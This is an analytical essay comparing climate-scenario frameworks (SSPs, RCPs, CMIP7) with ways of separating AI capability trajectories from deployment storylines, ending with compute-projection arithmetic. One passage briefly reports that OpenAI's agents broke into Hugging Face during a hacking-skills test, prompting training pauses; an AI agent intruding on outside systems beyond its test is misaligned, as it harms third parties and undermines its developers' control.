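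A row keeps the society fixed and changes the policy. Four of the seven newest climate scenarios use SSP2, so they make a convenient example, although their names refer to emissions and not to forcing. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimated the warming each would cause by running it through 841 versions of a simple climate model:

| Policy added to SSP2 | Scenario | Net CO₂ in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Warming in 2100, with 5–95% range (°C) |
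|---|---|---|---|
| Policies stay as they were in 2025 | Medium | 34 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| The same until 2040, then cuts to net zero by 2100 | Medium-low | −9 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Rapid cuts, to keep warming likely below 2 °C | Low | −9 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Rapid cuts, then very large removals of CO₂ | Low-to-negative | −25 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |

Each column of the table shows roughly what climate policy can change in one kind of society. A different integrated assessment model produced each of the four scenarios, so some of the differences between them may come from the models.

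A column does the opposite. It keeps the warming influence fixed and changes the society. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, give an example from the top of the range, where modelling teams built high-emissions scenarios from both SSP3 and SSP5:

| | SSP3 | SSP5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | High | Similar, often slightly higher |
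| Main reason | Rivalry between countries brings climate policy down | Fast-growing economies use a lot of fossil fuel |
| Ability to adapt | Low | High |

Suppose a health researcher wants to know how many people heatwaves would kill in each of these two worlds. The researcher can use the same weather data for both. In the SSP5 world, most people can afford air conditioning and a hospital bed, while in the SSP3 world many can't, so the number of deaths differs. Comparing scenarios along the column separates the effect of society from the effect of the climate.

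Van Vuuren and colleagues chose SSP3 for their High scenario because its difficulties with adaptation make it more useful for studying impacts. They chose SSP5 for a scenario in which emissions start high and then fall steeply, because a rich, technically advanced society could plausibly change course. The kind of society therefore affects the shape of a pathway, even if many kinds can produce the same emissions for a time.

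### Why the climate models don't need the story

The separation works largely because the reasons for emissions don't change their effect on the climate. CO₂ mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a Chinese power station has the same effect on global temperature as a tonne from American lorries. A climate model needs data on emissions or concentrations, land use, and natural influences such as volcanoes, but not on inequality, trade barriers or the price of solar panels.

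The separation also helps because detailed climate models need so much computing time that modelling groups can run only a few pathways. Meinshausen and colleagues call these models the bottleneck. Once a run exists, impact researchers can combine it with as many descriptions of society as they like. When demographers revised the SSPs in 2024 and raised SSP2's population in 2100 by a billion, researchers could in principle apply the new figures to existing climate runs.

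Soot, sulphur and changes in land use complicate this separation, because they act locally and their distribution depends on the society behind them. Two societies with identical global emissions might have smog in different places and so, perhaps, different regional rainfall. Meinshausen and colleagues conclude that complete separation isn't possible for these influences. Van Vuuren and colleagues are less worried, because different climate models don't yet agree on the regional effects. Their position is a reasonable working assumption, but it reflects the limits of current models as much as anything known about the climate.

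A larger omission is that climate change doesn't affect society within the scenarios. The modelling teams left out its effects on harvests, energy use and economic growth so that impact researchers wouldn't count them twice. In the High scenario, the world therefore warms by more than 3 °C with no effect on the economy. Van Vuuren and colleagues say they consider the scenario plausible only if there are no climate impacts. Having society affect the climate but not the reverse helps keep the modules separable, but it is less realistic in hotter scenarios.

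### Empty cells

Some combinations of society and forcing have no scenario because the models couldn't produce one. To reach a low forcing, an integrated assessment model typically raises the carbon price until emissions fall far enough. In the 2017 results from Riahi and colleagues, no model could bring SSP3 down to 2.6 W/m². SSP3 has a large population, slow technological improvement and governments that don't cooperate, so emissions don't fall fast enough at any carbon price the models can handle. At the high end, only SSP5 had emissions high enough to reach 8.5 W/m².

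An empty cell means that certain models found no solution, given certain limits on how fast people can build power stations or change farming. This doesn't prove that the future is impossible, since a breakthrough or a political upheaval might break those limits. An outsider can find out which assumption prevented a solution, change it and rerun the model. The UK's experts rejected combinations of AI outcomes by judgement, which leaves outsiders much less to check.

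Many other cells are empty or nearly so because nobody did the work. According to Meinshausen and colleagues, more than 90% of the 1,202 scenarios with a climate assessment in the IPCC's latest database on cutting emissions use SSP2. None of the seven new scenarios uses SSP4. In the last round of coordinated climate modelling, no group ran SSP1-4.5 or SSP3-4.5. Impact researchers generally take the climate from SSP2-4.5 and vary population and income afterwards. This is a legitimate use of a modular framework, but a matrix can offer far more combinations than researchers will ever examine.

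### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

The framework's best-known failure concerns RCP8.5, its highest pathway. When researchers selected it, its CO₂ emissions were at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. Moss and colleagues warned against using it as the no-policy reference for the other three pathways, because the four came from different models with different assumptions about economies and technology.

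Many studies nonetheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what happens if nobody acts. If an analyst compares flood damage under RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 and calls the difference the benefit of climate policy, that figure also includes the effects of any differences in growth and technology between the underlying scenarios. The SSP labels make this mistake easier to see. SSP5-8.5 is the no-policy end of the SSP5 row, so comparing it with a lower SSP5 scenario isolates the effect of policy, whereas SSP1-2.6 differs from it in both society and policy.

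Critics, including Ritchie and Dowlatabadi in 2017 and Hausfather and Peters in 2020, also questioned whether emissions could plausibly get that high. The pathway assumes that coal use expands enormously, but coal use has levelled off, and solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become cheap.

The modular design may have encouraged the misuse. A climate scientist could download RCP8.5 without reading about its coal assumptions, and the number 8.5 gave no reason to doubt them. Scientists also had a good scientific reason to choose it, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variations in the weather.

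A very high pathway can still be useful for stress tests, because climate models disagree about how much warming a given amount of CO₂ causes. Meinshausen and colleagues suggest that a high-emissions run could stand in for a world with moderate emissions and a more sensitive climate, until researchers systematically explore that combination directly. This supports using RCP8.5 to plan sea walls, but it doesn't make the pathway a forecast.

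The newest set of scenarios drops emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues call them implausible, citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Hausfather puts the new High scenario at 55 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year in 2100 and 3.3 °C of warming, compared with 126 billion tonnes and about 4.6 °C in SSP5-8.5. He attributes only about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C gap between SSP5-8.5 and today's policies to real progress, and the rest to the fact that the old scenario was never very likely. Hausfather was a critic of the old pathway, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his estimate is a reason not to credit the whole revision to climate policy.

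Pielke, a critic of how researchers have used the high pathways, describes SSP5-8.5 as a retired reference scenario, but its retirement doesn't rule out extreme warming. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* points out that the world could still easily pass 4 °C under the new High scenario if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate or the carbon cycle amplifies warming more strongly. Hausfather calculates around a 60% chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 in that scenario.

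### Slow updates and the latest redesign

Working in parallel shortened the process, but it remained slow. For the last round, integrated assessment modellers began producing data in 2015, and the final climate runs came in 2020. Impact studies could start only after that. By then, five of the projected years had already passed, and the IPCC's 2022 report on impacts made only limited use of the new results.

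The next round is CMIP7, the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. Its designers met in June 2023, and modellers started work on the scenarios in September 2024. The first climate runs took place in spring 2026, and the emissions data became public on 1 September. The runs are meant for the IPCC's next assessment, but Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* reports that governments haven't agreed when it will be published.

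The redesign responds to several of the earlier complaints:

- The names, such as High, Medium and Very Low, describe emissions and no longer include an SSP number. Each scenario still has an SSP underneath, but Van Vuuren and colleagues treat it as an illustration and expect researchers to combine the climate results with other societies.
- No scenario assumes a world without climate policy. Medium keeps the policies of 2025, and High assumes that governments roll policies back. The designers say that Medium isn't the most likely future and High isn't business as usual.
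- Scenario emissions match observations up to 2023, and modellers had to stay close to current trends until 2025, so the pathways don't drift away from reality before anyone uses them.
- Most climate models will receive CO₂ emissions, where earlier rounds supplied CO₂ concentrations. Each model works out how much of the gas plants and oceans absorb, so disagreement about absorption now appears in the results.

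The last change moves the boundary between the modules one step up the chain. The old boundary gave every model the same concentrations, which made results easy to compare but hid a real source of uncertainty. Choosing where to divide a framework is therefore partly a choice about which uncertainties users see.

### If AI changes every driver

The SSPs run to 2100, and their original narratives were written well before the recent advances in AI. Carlsen and colleagues discussed this in a 2024 commentary in *One Earth*. According to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), they argue that AI could affect all the drivers in the SSPs and is developing so fast that it could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

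However much work machines do in 2070, a climate model will still take only emissions and other physical inputs, so the boundary between society and climate would hold. The difficulty is on the society side, where AI could change income, education, energy use, inequality and the pace of invention all at once. If it did, an analyst couldn't update just one of these drivers.

The emissions formula shows how large the error could be. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes people 50% richer by some date, while better engineering cuts energy per unit of output and CO₂ per unit of energy by 20% each. With the same population, emissions become 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96 times what they were, a fall of 4%. An analyst who updated only income would report a rise of 50%. The analyst could just as easily underestimate emissions, for example if data centres run on gas and the efficiency gains never come.

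The demographic and economic figures can also become outdated together. The 2024 revision lowered projected income per person in 2100 by 10–25% in most of the SSPs. Widespread automation might push income back up, possibly in all five societies. The set would then still cover a range of political conditions, but its growth projections would all be wrong.

One remedy would be to write a slow-AI and a fast-AI version of each SSP. That would double the number of SSPs from five to ten, even though researchers already leave most of the existing matrix unused. Each version would also need its own estimates of income, energy use and technology, made together from a single story. The SRES rule against mixing components from different scenarios would still apply to these estimates.

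## Whether deployment assumptions can be separated from capability trajectories

Climate researchers can describe societies and calculate warming separately because a tonne of CO₂ has the same effect on global temperature whoever emits it. An AI framework with the same design would offer a few capability trajectories, and users would add their own deployment storylines. A ministry worried about cyberattacks could then assume the same 2030 models and change only who can download them. It can't do this with the UK's five scenarios.

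An analyst can forecast capability first and deployment second even if deployment depends heavily on capability, just as flood damage depends on warming. This order doesn't work if capability also depends strongly on deployment, because the analyst then can't calculate what AI will be able to do in 2030 without first assuming how people will use it in 2028.

The case for separation has three premises:

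- Capability and deployment move at different speeds, so one timeline can't describe both.
- The same capability permits many kinds of deployment, so a capability trajectory doesn't fix the storyline.
- Deployment has only a weak effect on later capability, so a new storyline leaves the trajectory roughly where it was.

There is fairly good evidence that capability and deployment advance at different speeds and that there are many kinds of deployment. The claim that deployment has only a weak effect on capability is plausible for most uses of AI over a few years, but it could easily fail for AI that developers use in their own research.

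### Capability moves faster than adoption

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from invention to effect into three stages. The first stage, capability, begins when a single system can perform the task, most likely inside the company that built the system. Operational deployment begins when people integrate the capability into widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure.

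In the United States, capability has moved faster than adoption. According to Sarma and colleagues, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which means they more than tripled each year. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. The comparison is rough, because a share can't exceed 100% and a time horizon has no ceiling, but adoption was still far below 100%.

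The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, with some growth over the period. The figures come from a survey that the Bureau runs every two weeks. They don't continue the earlier series, because the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025 and now asks about AI in any business function.

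Firms' plans have predicted adoption a few months ahead fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June matched this figure. There is no comparable survey for predicting what models will be able to do in six months.

Estimates of how many Americans or American firms use AI range from 18% to 86%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, gives the 18% figure. The 86% figure, from The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), covers people who attended a Goldman Sachs business programme and may be unusually keen on new tools. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, gives a figure in between.

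| Who or what the survey counted | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function, late 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Individuals using generative AI for work, November 2025 | About 41% | Allen |
| US firms whose executives report some use of AI, late 2025 to January 2026 | 78% | @IT |
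| Small firms in the Goldman Sachs programme, August 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |

Firms also vary in how deeply they use AI. Only 15% of the Goldman Sachs firms had fully integrated it into their core operations. In the four-country survey, 89% of firms reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. A storyline in which "half of firms use AI" is too vague for downstream analysis unless it specifies how use is measured and what the firms do with the systems.

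Separating deployment assumptions from capability trajectories is useful only if the same capability trajectory can lead to different levels of deployment. A lag between the two isn't enough. If every firm adopted each new capability exactly five years after it appeared, the capability trajectory would still determine adoption completely.

### The same models in different hands

AI use differs widely among American firms. In the U.S. Census Bureau's figures for early May 2026, about 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14% in retail. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. Differences in the available models can't explain these gaps, since firms could mostly buy the same ones at the time.

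Even one company's gains depend on where it uses AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it is merged.

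The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to correct for other changes at the company. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The study's main estimate of the gain within developers is more conservative, at a factor of 1.46. Adoption raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

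The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than as typical of the industry. The study also did not randomly assign developers to use AI. Two alternative statistical methods gave a much smaller average effect of adoption, and one of those estimates wasn't statistically significant.

He and his colleagues also tried and failed to separate the effect of better models from that of practice. Three major models came out during the study, but an invented release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real release dates. Use was rising so fast throughout the company that any date in that period would have looked like a turning point. Analysts can define capability and deployment separately, but when both rise together in the historical data, they may not be able to estimate the effect of each.

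### From more code to more software

Greater capability at one task can also produce much less at the end of a process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, since many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. These are the cumulative effects after developers adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

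| What the researchers counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 30% |

In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The study mostly covers public code and leaves out software that companies write for themselves, so the losses between stages may differ for that software.

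Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links. Software has to pass through several stages, and people still do some of the work at each. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. A single stage might look like this, if both inputs start at 1 and count equally (an assumption made here for simplicity):

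Output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

Output rises by 21% if AI's part doubles and by 26% if it grows tenfold, and 26% is also the limit however large AI's part becomes. A projection of coding ability is therefore a poor guide to the amount of useful software unless the storyline also includes assumptions about who reviews the code and who wants the product.

### Can capable AI remove the barriers to its own use?

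The 26% limit applies only as long as people do the other half of the work. Those who expect AI to spread slowly and those who expect it to spread fast disagree mainly about whether people will keep doing that half.

Sarma and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for the view that deployment will be slow. On this view, however good the models are, firms need regulatory approval, liability insurance, new infrastructure and different working practices. Workers and voters may resist. Productivity may stay flat for years while firms retrain people and reorganise, as it did with electricity. Signing up for a chatbot takes a minute, so the number of users provides little evidence about any of this.

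Their opponents, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, think that history is a poor guide because earlier technologies, such as electric motors, couldn't help with their own installation. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI system could learn a firm's procedures on the job and solve its own deployment problems, and that competition between companies and between countries would push managers to let it. If they are right, the part of the matrix that combines very high capability with slow deployment contains no plausible scenarios.

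The company studied by He and colleagues offers some evidence for both sides. The number of pull requests each reviewer handled doubled, which is the kind of human bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But within months of the new target, AI tools were checking more pull requests than people were. The share with at least one human review eventually fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, but this is a coarse measure of quality that doesn't capture security flaws or code that is hard to maintain.

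Managers can sometimes remove a bottleneck by giving the AI more autonomy. Other barriers seem harder to remove. A better coding model doesn't give people more hours in which to use apps, and it would still need outside approval before a hospital could use it. Sarma and colleagues doubt that gradual evidence will resolve the dispute, since today's adoption figures may be little help in predicting the adoption of far more capable systems. For now, a framework should pair its highest capability trajectory with both slow and fast deployment, whereas the UK set includes only the fast version.

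### How use pays for compute

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, investment buys effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. The economy then produces more, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. A scenario in which firms stop adopting AI should therefore also assume less money for future training.

Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that AI would have to bring in around $650 billion a year to justify the infrastructure that big technology firms plan to build by 2030. Revenue was about $50 billion in the winter of 2025–26. That figure is probably already well out of date, but the planned investment still depends on future customers.

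Two things weaken the link between deployment and capability. Investors pay for expected use, so spending can grow for years ahead of revenue, then fall suddenly if they lose confidence. Revenue also depends on how much AI customers buy, which may have little to do with how much they benefit from it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI developer Anthropic, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Some of the extra spending came from a switch from another tool, but a storyline with disappointing productivity could still have high AI revenue.

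Finally, serving customers uses chips. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) points out that running models often takes much more compute than training them. It cites Google's report that 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021 went on running models. While chips are scarce, wider use of models could even slow the next training run, although the revenue would later pay for more chips.

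A simple calculation estimates the size of the effect. Effective compute grows each year by the product of the growth factors for spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. The rates here are illustrative, though a threefold yearly gain in efficiency is within the range of roughly 2 to 6 times that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite.

| Growth factor | Adoption continues | Adoption stalls |
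|---|---|---|
| Spending, per year | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Computation per dollar, per year | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms, per year | 3 | 3 |
| Effective compute, per year | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| Effective compute after three years | 593 | 163 |

After three years, the first path is ahead by a factor of (2.0/1.3)³, or about 3.6. Effective compute on that path grows by a factor of 8.4 a year, so that lead equals ln(3.6)/ln(8.4) ≈ 0.6 years of progress, or about seven months. The slower path reaches the first path's three-year level nine months later.

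For comparison, if algorithms might improve by a factor of either 2 or 6 a year, that uncertainty alone could make a 27-fold (3³) difference to effective compute after three years. Ignoring the effect of adoption on spending is therefore a fairly small error over three years, but over ten years it grows to a factor of about 74, or two years of progress.

### AI inside the laboratories

AI companies also use AI to develop AI. This kind of deployment needs no customers, and most of the barriers that slow adoption in hospitals or banks don't apply. Its effect on capability could be much larger than the effect of revenue.

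It is difficult to measure how much AI speeds up research. Sarma and colleagues report that AI automates some of the engineering work in research, but most of the evidence comes from people at the leading laboratories, who have reasons to emphasise it. They also cite a trial in which METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed they had been 20% faster. Larger gains in newer studies suggest that the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

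Faster work might not mean faster progress, because new ideas may become harder to find and laboratories might need more automation just to keep up the present pace. If AI research has weak links like those in software development, people's judgement about which experiments to run could also limit the gains. With the single-stage formula above, research would then go at most 26% faster.

That limit disappears if AI also chooses the experiments and interprets the results. Some researchers expect that capability would then rise very quickly inside a laboratory before most people in the wider economy noticed. Others expect shortages of chips and data to keep holding progress back.

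People who expect fast progress inside laboratories may therefore agree with economic sceptics that capability and adoption can diverge. The sceptics expect adoption to lag because organisations change slowly, and the others expect laboratories to advance capability quickly in private. Neither view supports separating capability from what happens inside the laboratories. A framework should probably treat laboratories' use of AI for research as part of the capability trajectory, and let the storyline set everyone else's use.

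### Incidents that stop training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models again after another incident, and said it would resume once it was confident it had enough additional safeguards.

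These pauses show that events can interrupt a trajectory, but they are weak evidence that deployment feeds back into it. The July incident happened in testing and the September one in a training run, so both could have happened even if OpenAI had had no customers. The pauses depended on what the models could do, how well OpenAI contained them, and how its managers reacted. A storyline about safety rules therefore affects the trajectory even if it doesn't cover adoption.

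A short pause at one company has little effect on the overall trajectory if its competitors carry on, and the company may lose less time than the pause lasts if its researchers use the break to prepare the next training run. A three-month halt in progress across the whole field would delay the trajectory by three months, which is less than the delay in the example of stalled adoption.

The following table compares the possible feedbacks, each measured against the path where adoption continues. The second row assumes that researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so lower spending also slows algorithmic progress. All the assumptions are illustrative.

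| Change to the path | Effective compute after three years | Progress gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 1.3 times a year | 3.6 times lower | 7 months lost |
| The same, and algorithms improve 2.5 times a year | 6.3 times lower | 10 months lost |
| AI makes research on algorithms 26% faster | 2.4 times higher | 5 months gained |
| AI makes research on algorithms twice as fast | 27 times higher | 19 months gained |
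| All progress stops for three months | 1.7 times lower | 3 months lost |

Doubling the speed of research has by far the largest effect. The calculation understates this effect because it holds the speed-up constant, when better models would presumably speed up research further.

### Looking for an equivalent of radiative forcing

A modular framework also needs an output from one module that the other can use as input. In climate research this is mainly radiative forcing, which summarises most of the information about a society that climate models require. An AI equivalent would have to summarise everything about AI development that matters to a downstream analyst, who would then add assumptions about access, adoption and autonomy.

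Training compute is the easiest measure of capability to count. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) use a similar measure. They assume that a country's total computing power in zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ operations per second) determines its national power in AI, though they also propose counting its most advanced models. They leave improvements in training methods out of their model. If those improvements made training 3 times as efficient each year, the same training run after three years would match one that used 27 times as much compute today.

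Training compute also doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer questions. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a pattern in which accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of this compute, so each tenfold increase adds a similar number of percentage points. A bank that can pay for long runs may therefore get better results from a model than a village school does. This makes the modules harder to separate, because a user's budget belongs to deployment but affects what the system can do.

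Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms. But *GATE* acknowledges that a single number can't show how algorithmic improvements vary with the scale of training, and that its framework leaves out the quality and availability of data. Effective compute also can't be measured directly, because somebody has to estimate the algorithmic factor. It works well enough inside a model of AI development, but it is of almost no use to the ministry, because a figure in effective FLOP doesn't show whether an AI model can break into a hospital's computer systems.

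The time horizon is closer to what users care about. Sarma and colleagues suggest that it may be more informative than traditional benchmarks for tracking progress towards automated research. Its weakness is that a model's skills are uneven across tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. A long horizon in programming therefore doesn't guarantee a long one in law. Even in programming, a 50% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can try a thousand targets but useless to a firm that needs the job done properly the first time.

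Capability levels described in words, like the three trajectories in the UK report's Annex A, can cover several skills at once and are easy to understand. But analysts can't do arithmetic with them, and two people may read the same description differently. The descriptions can also include unnoticed assumptions about deployment. For example, the UK report's take-off level assumes that developers let AI do AI research.

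None of these works as well as forcing. The best substitute is probably a short profile for each year of a trajectory, giving a described level, time horizons for the relevant fields at two success rates, and the cost of running the model. Modellers can use effective compute to calculate the profile without including it there. The ministry would need a profile for hacking and an employment department would need one for office work, both from the same trajectory.

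### When the parts have to be solved together

Separation is a fair approximation when the question concerns the next three years or so, companies have already committed most of the money for chips and data centres, and AI speeds up its own development only modestly. It also works better for questions about use outside the laboratories. An analyst can test it on a particular case:

1. Choose a capability trajectory and write the deployment storyline.
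2. Work out what the storyline implies for spending on compute, for AI's part in research and for pauses in training.
3. Convert the difference from the trajectory's own assumptions into months of progress.
4. Keep the pair if the shift is small compared with the uncertainty in the trajectory. Otherwise choose another trajectory, or use a model that calculates both parts together.

If wide adoption brings more compute, high capability and high adoption are somewhat more likely to occur together than if they were independent. An analyst who combines separate capability and deployment modules and gives every combination equal weight will underestimate how often this happens. The error matters little for a stress test, but even a small one can make an average across the combinations misleading because it always goes in the same direction.

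Deployment assumptions and capability trajectories have to be modelled together when AI does most AI research, when the scenario covers ten years or more, when it includes a collapse in investment, or when a policy acts directly on the capability trajectory. For example, a ministry can test faster patching of hospital software against a fixed set of AI models, because the patching barely affects what developers train next. It can't test a limit on large training runs that way, because the limit is meant to change which models exist.

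## How compute and capability trajectories are calculated

Forecasters usually start a capability trajectory with how much companies spend on chips. They estimate how much computation the money buys, how much of that computation goes into training one model, and what that model can do. The early steps are mostly multiplication, but they disagree much more about the model's capabilities.

### From spending to effective compute

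For a developer's largest training run, the calculation is:

Training compute = spending × computation per dollar × share of computation that goes into the run

Effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is in dollars a year, computation per dollar is in FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency is a multiple of its value in a base year. Their growth factors multiply in the same way, as in the earlier example of stalled adoption.

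The share of compute that goes into the largest training run can matter a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. A developer in that position could double its largest run without buying more chips, but only about three times before the share reached 100%.

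Cunningham and colleagues also collect estimates of how fast the inputs are growing:

| What grows | Factor per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models, since 2010 | 4–5 |
| Total AI chip capacity | 3.3 |
| Staff at leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2–3 |
| AI companies' revenue | About 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, pretraining at small scale | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5 |
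| Algorithmic efficiency, pretraining (a separate estimate) | 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, all stages of training | 3.5 or 10 |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data.

If the largest runs grow 4.5 times a year while chip capacity grows 3.3 times, each year's largest run uses about 1.4 times the previous year's share of the world's AI chips. That share can keep growing for a while, but not forever.

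Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same performance. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 per year (700^(1/7)).

A single old model is a limited reference point for measuring capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The method doesn't assume any particular relationship between capability and compute. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

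The rates in the table differ partly because they measure different things. An improvement in how a developer trains a model after pretraining counts towards the rate of 10 but not the rate of 3. The two rates for different scales are a more serious problem. If new algorithms save more compute in large runs than in small ones, some of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on runs getting bigger. Multiplying compute growth by algorithmic progress as if they were independent would then overstate progress once compute stops growing.

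### A projection to the start of 2030

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, puts the largest training run at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as of the start of 2025. Growth of 4.5 times a year for five years multiplies that by about 1,850, giving 9.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start of 2030.

Whether anyone can carry out such a run depends on money, power and chips. Suppose it lasts four months and the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical peak speed.

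- Money: Epoch AI's model starts from 10¹⁸ FLOP per year for each dollar of chips, improving at an initial rate of 27.5% a year. Continuous growth at that rate makes it 4 × 10¹⁸ by 2030. If one developer can put $100 billion of chips into the run, it gets 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹⁸ × ⅓ × 0.4 = 5.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
- Power: suppose the developer can get 5 gigawatts, and a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second needs 0.35 kilowatts in 2030, including cooling. That gives 6.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
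- Chips: the same model puts the computation available for running AI worldwide at about 10²⁸ FLOP a year at the start of 2025, after a large allowance for chips that nobody could use for it. At 3.3 times a year, this reaches 3.9 × 10³⁰. A developer with a tenth of it could use 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in four months.

The $100 billion, the 5 gigawatts, the tenth and the power per chip are invented. With these numbers, money is the tightest limit and cuts the run to 5.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The trend is 1.7 times higher, a difference of about four months of growth. Doubling the budget would help very little, because the developer would run out of power at 6.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

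The calculation leaves out the cost of buildings and networking, so $100 billion in total would buy fewer chips. It also leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data from each other. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggesting that such delays could severely limit training beyond a threshold somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP, a range that includes this run.

The next step is to multiply by algorithmic efficiency, with the start of 2025 as the base:

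| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over five years | Effective compute in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 98 | 5.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 3 times | 243 | 1.3 × 10³¹ |
| 10 times | 100,000 | 5.3 × 10³³ |

The highest result is about a thousand times the lowest, whereas the three physical and financial limits differ by a factor of less than three. Analysts would therefore probably gain more from examining a range of figures for algorithms than from refining the forecast of power supply. Better data would help, but Cunningham and colleagues say that training compute figures for models since 2024 are scarce.

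### Cotra's threshold

The oldest of the three main ways to forecast capability from compute is to estimate how much training compute a very capable system would need, then find the year in which projected compute reaches that amount. Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020 with "biological anchors", which are comparisons with the computation in a human brain or over the course of evolution.

One such comparison assumes that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life. Developers have already used more than that to train a model, so this anchor alone would give far too low an estimate. Cotra's central estimate for an AI system that could transform the economy was about 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, roughly three trillion times higher. Epoch AI uses this estimate as a default and allows a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on Cotra's distribution.

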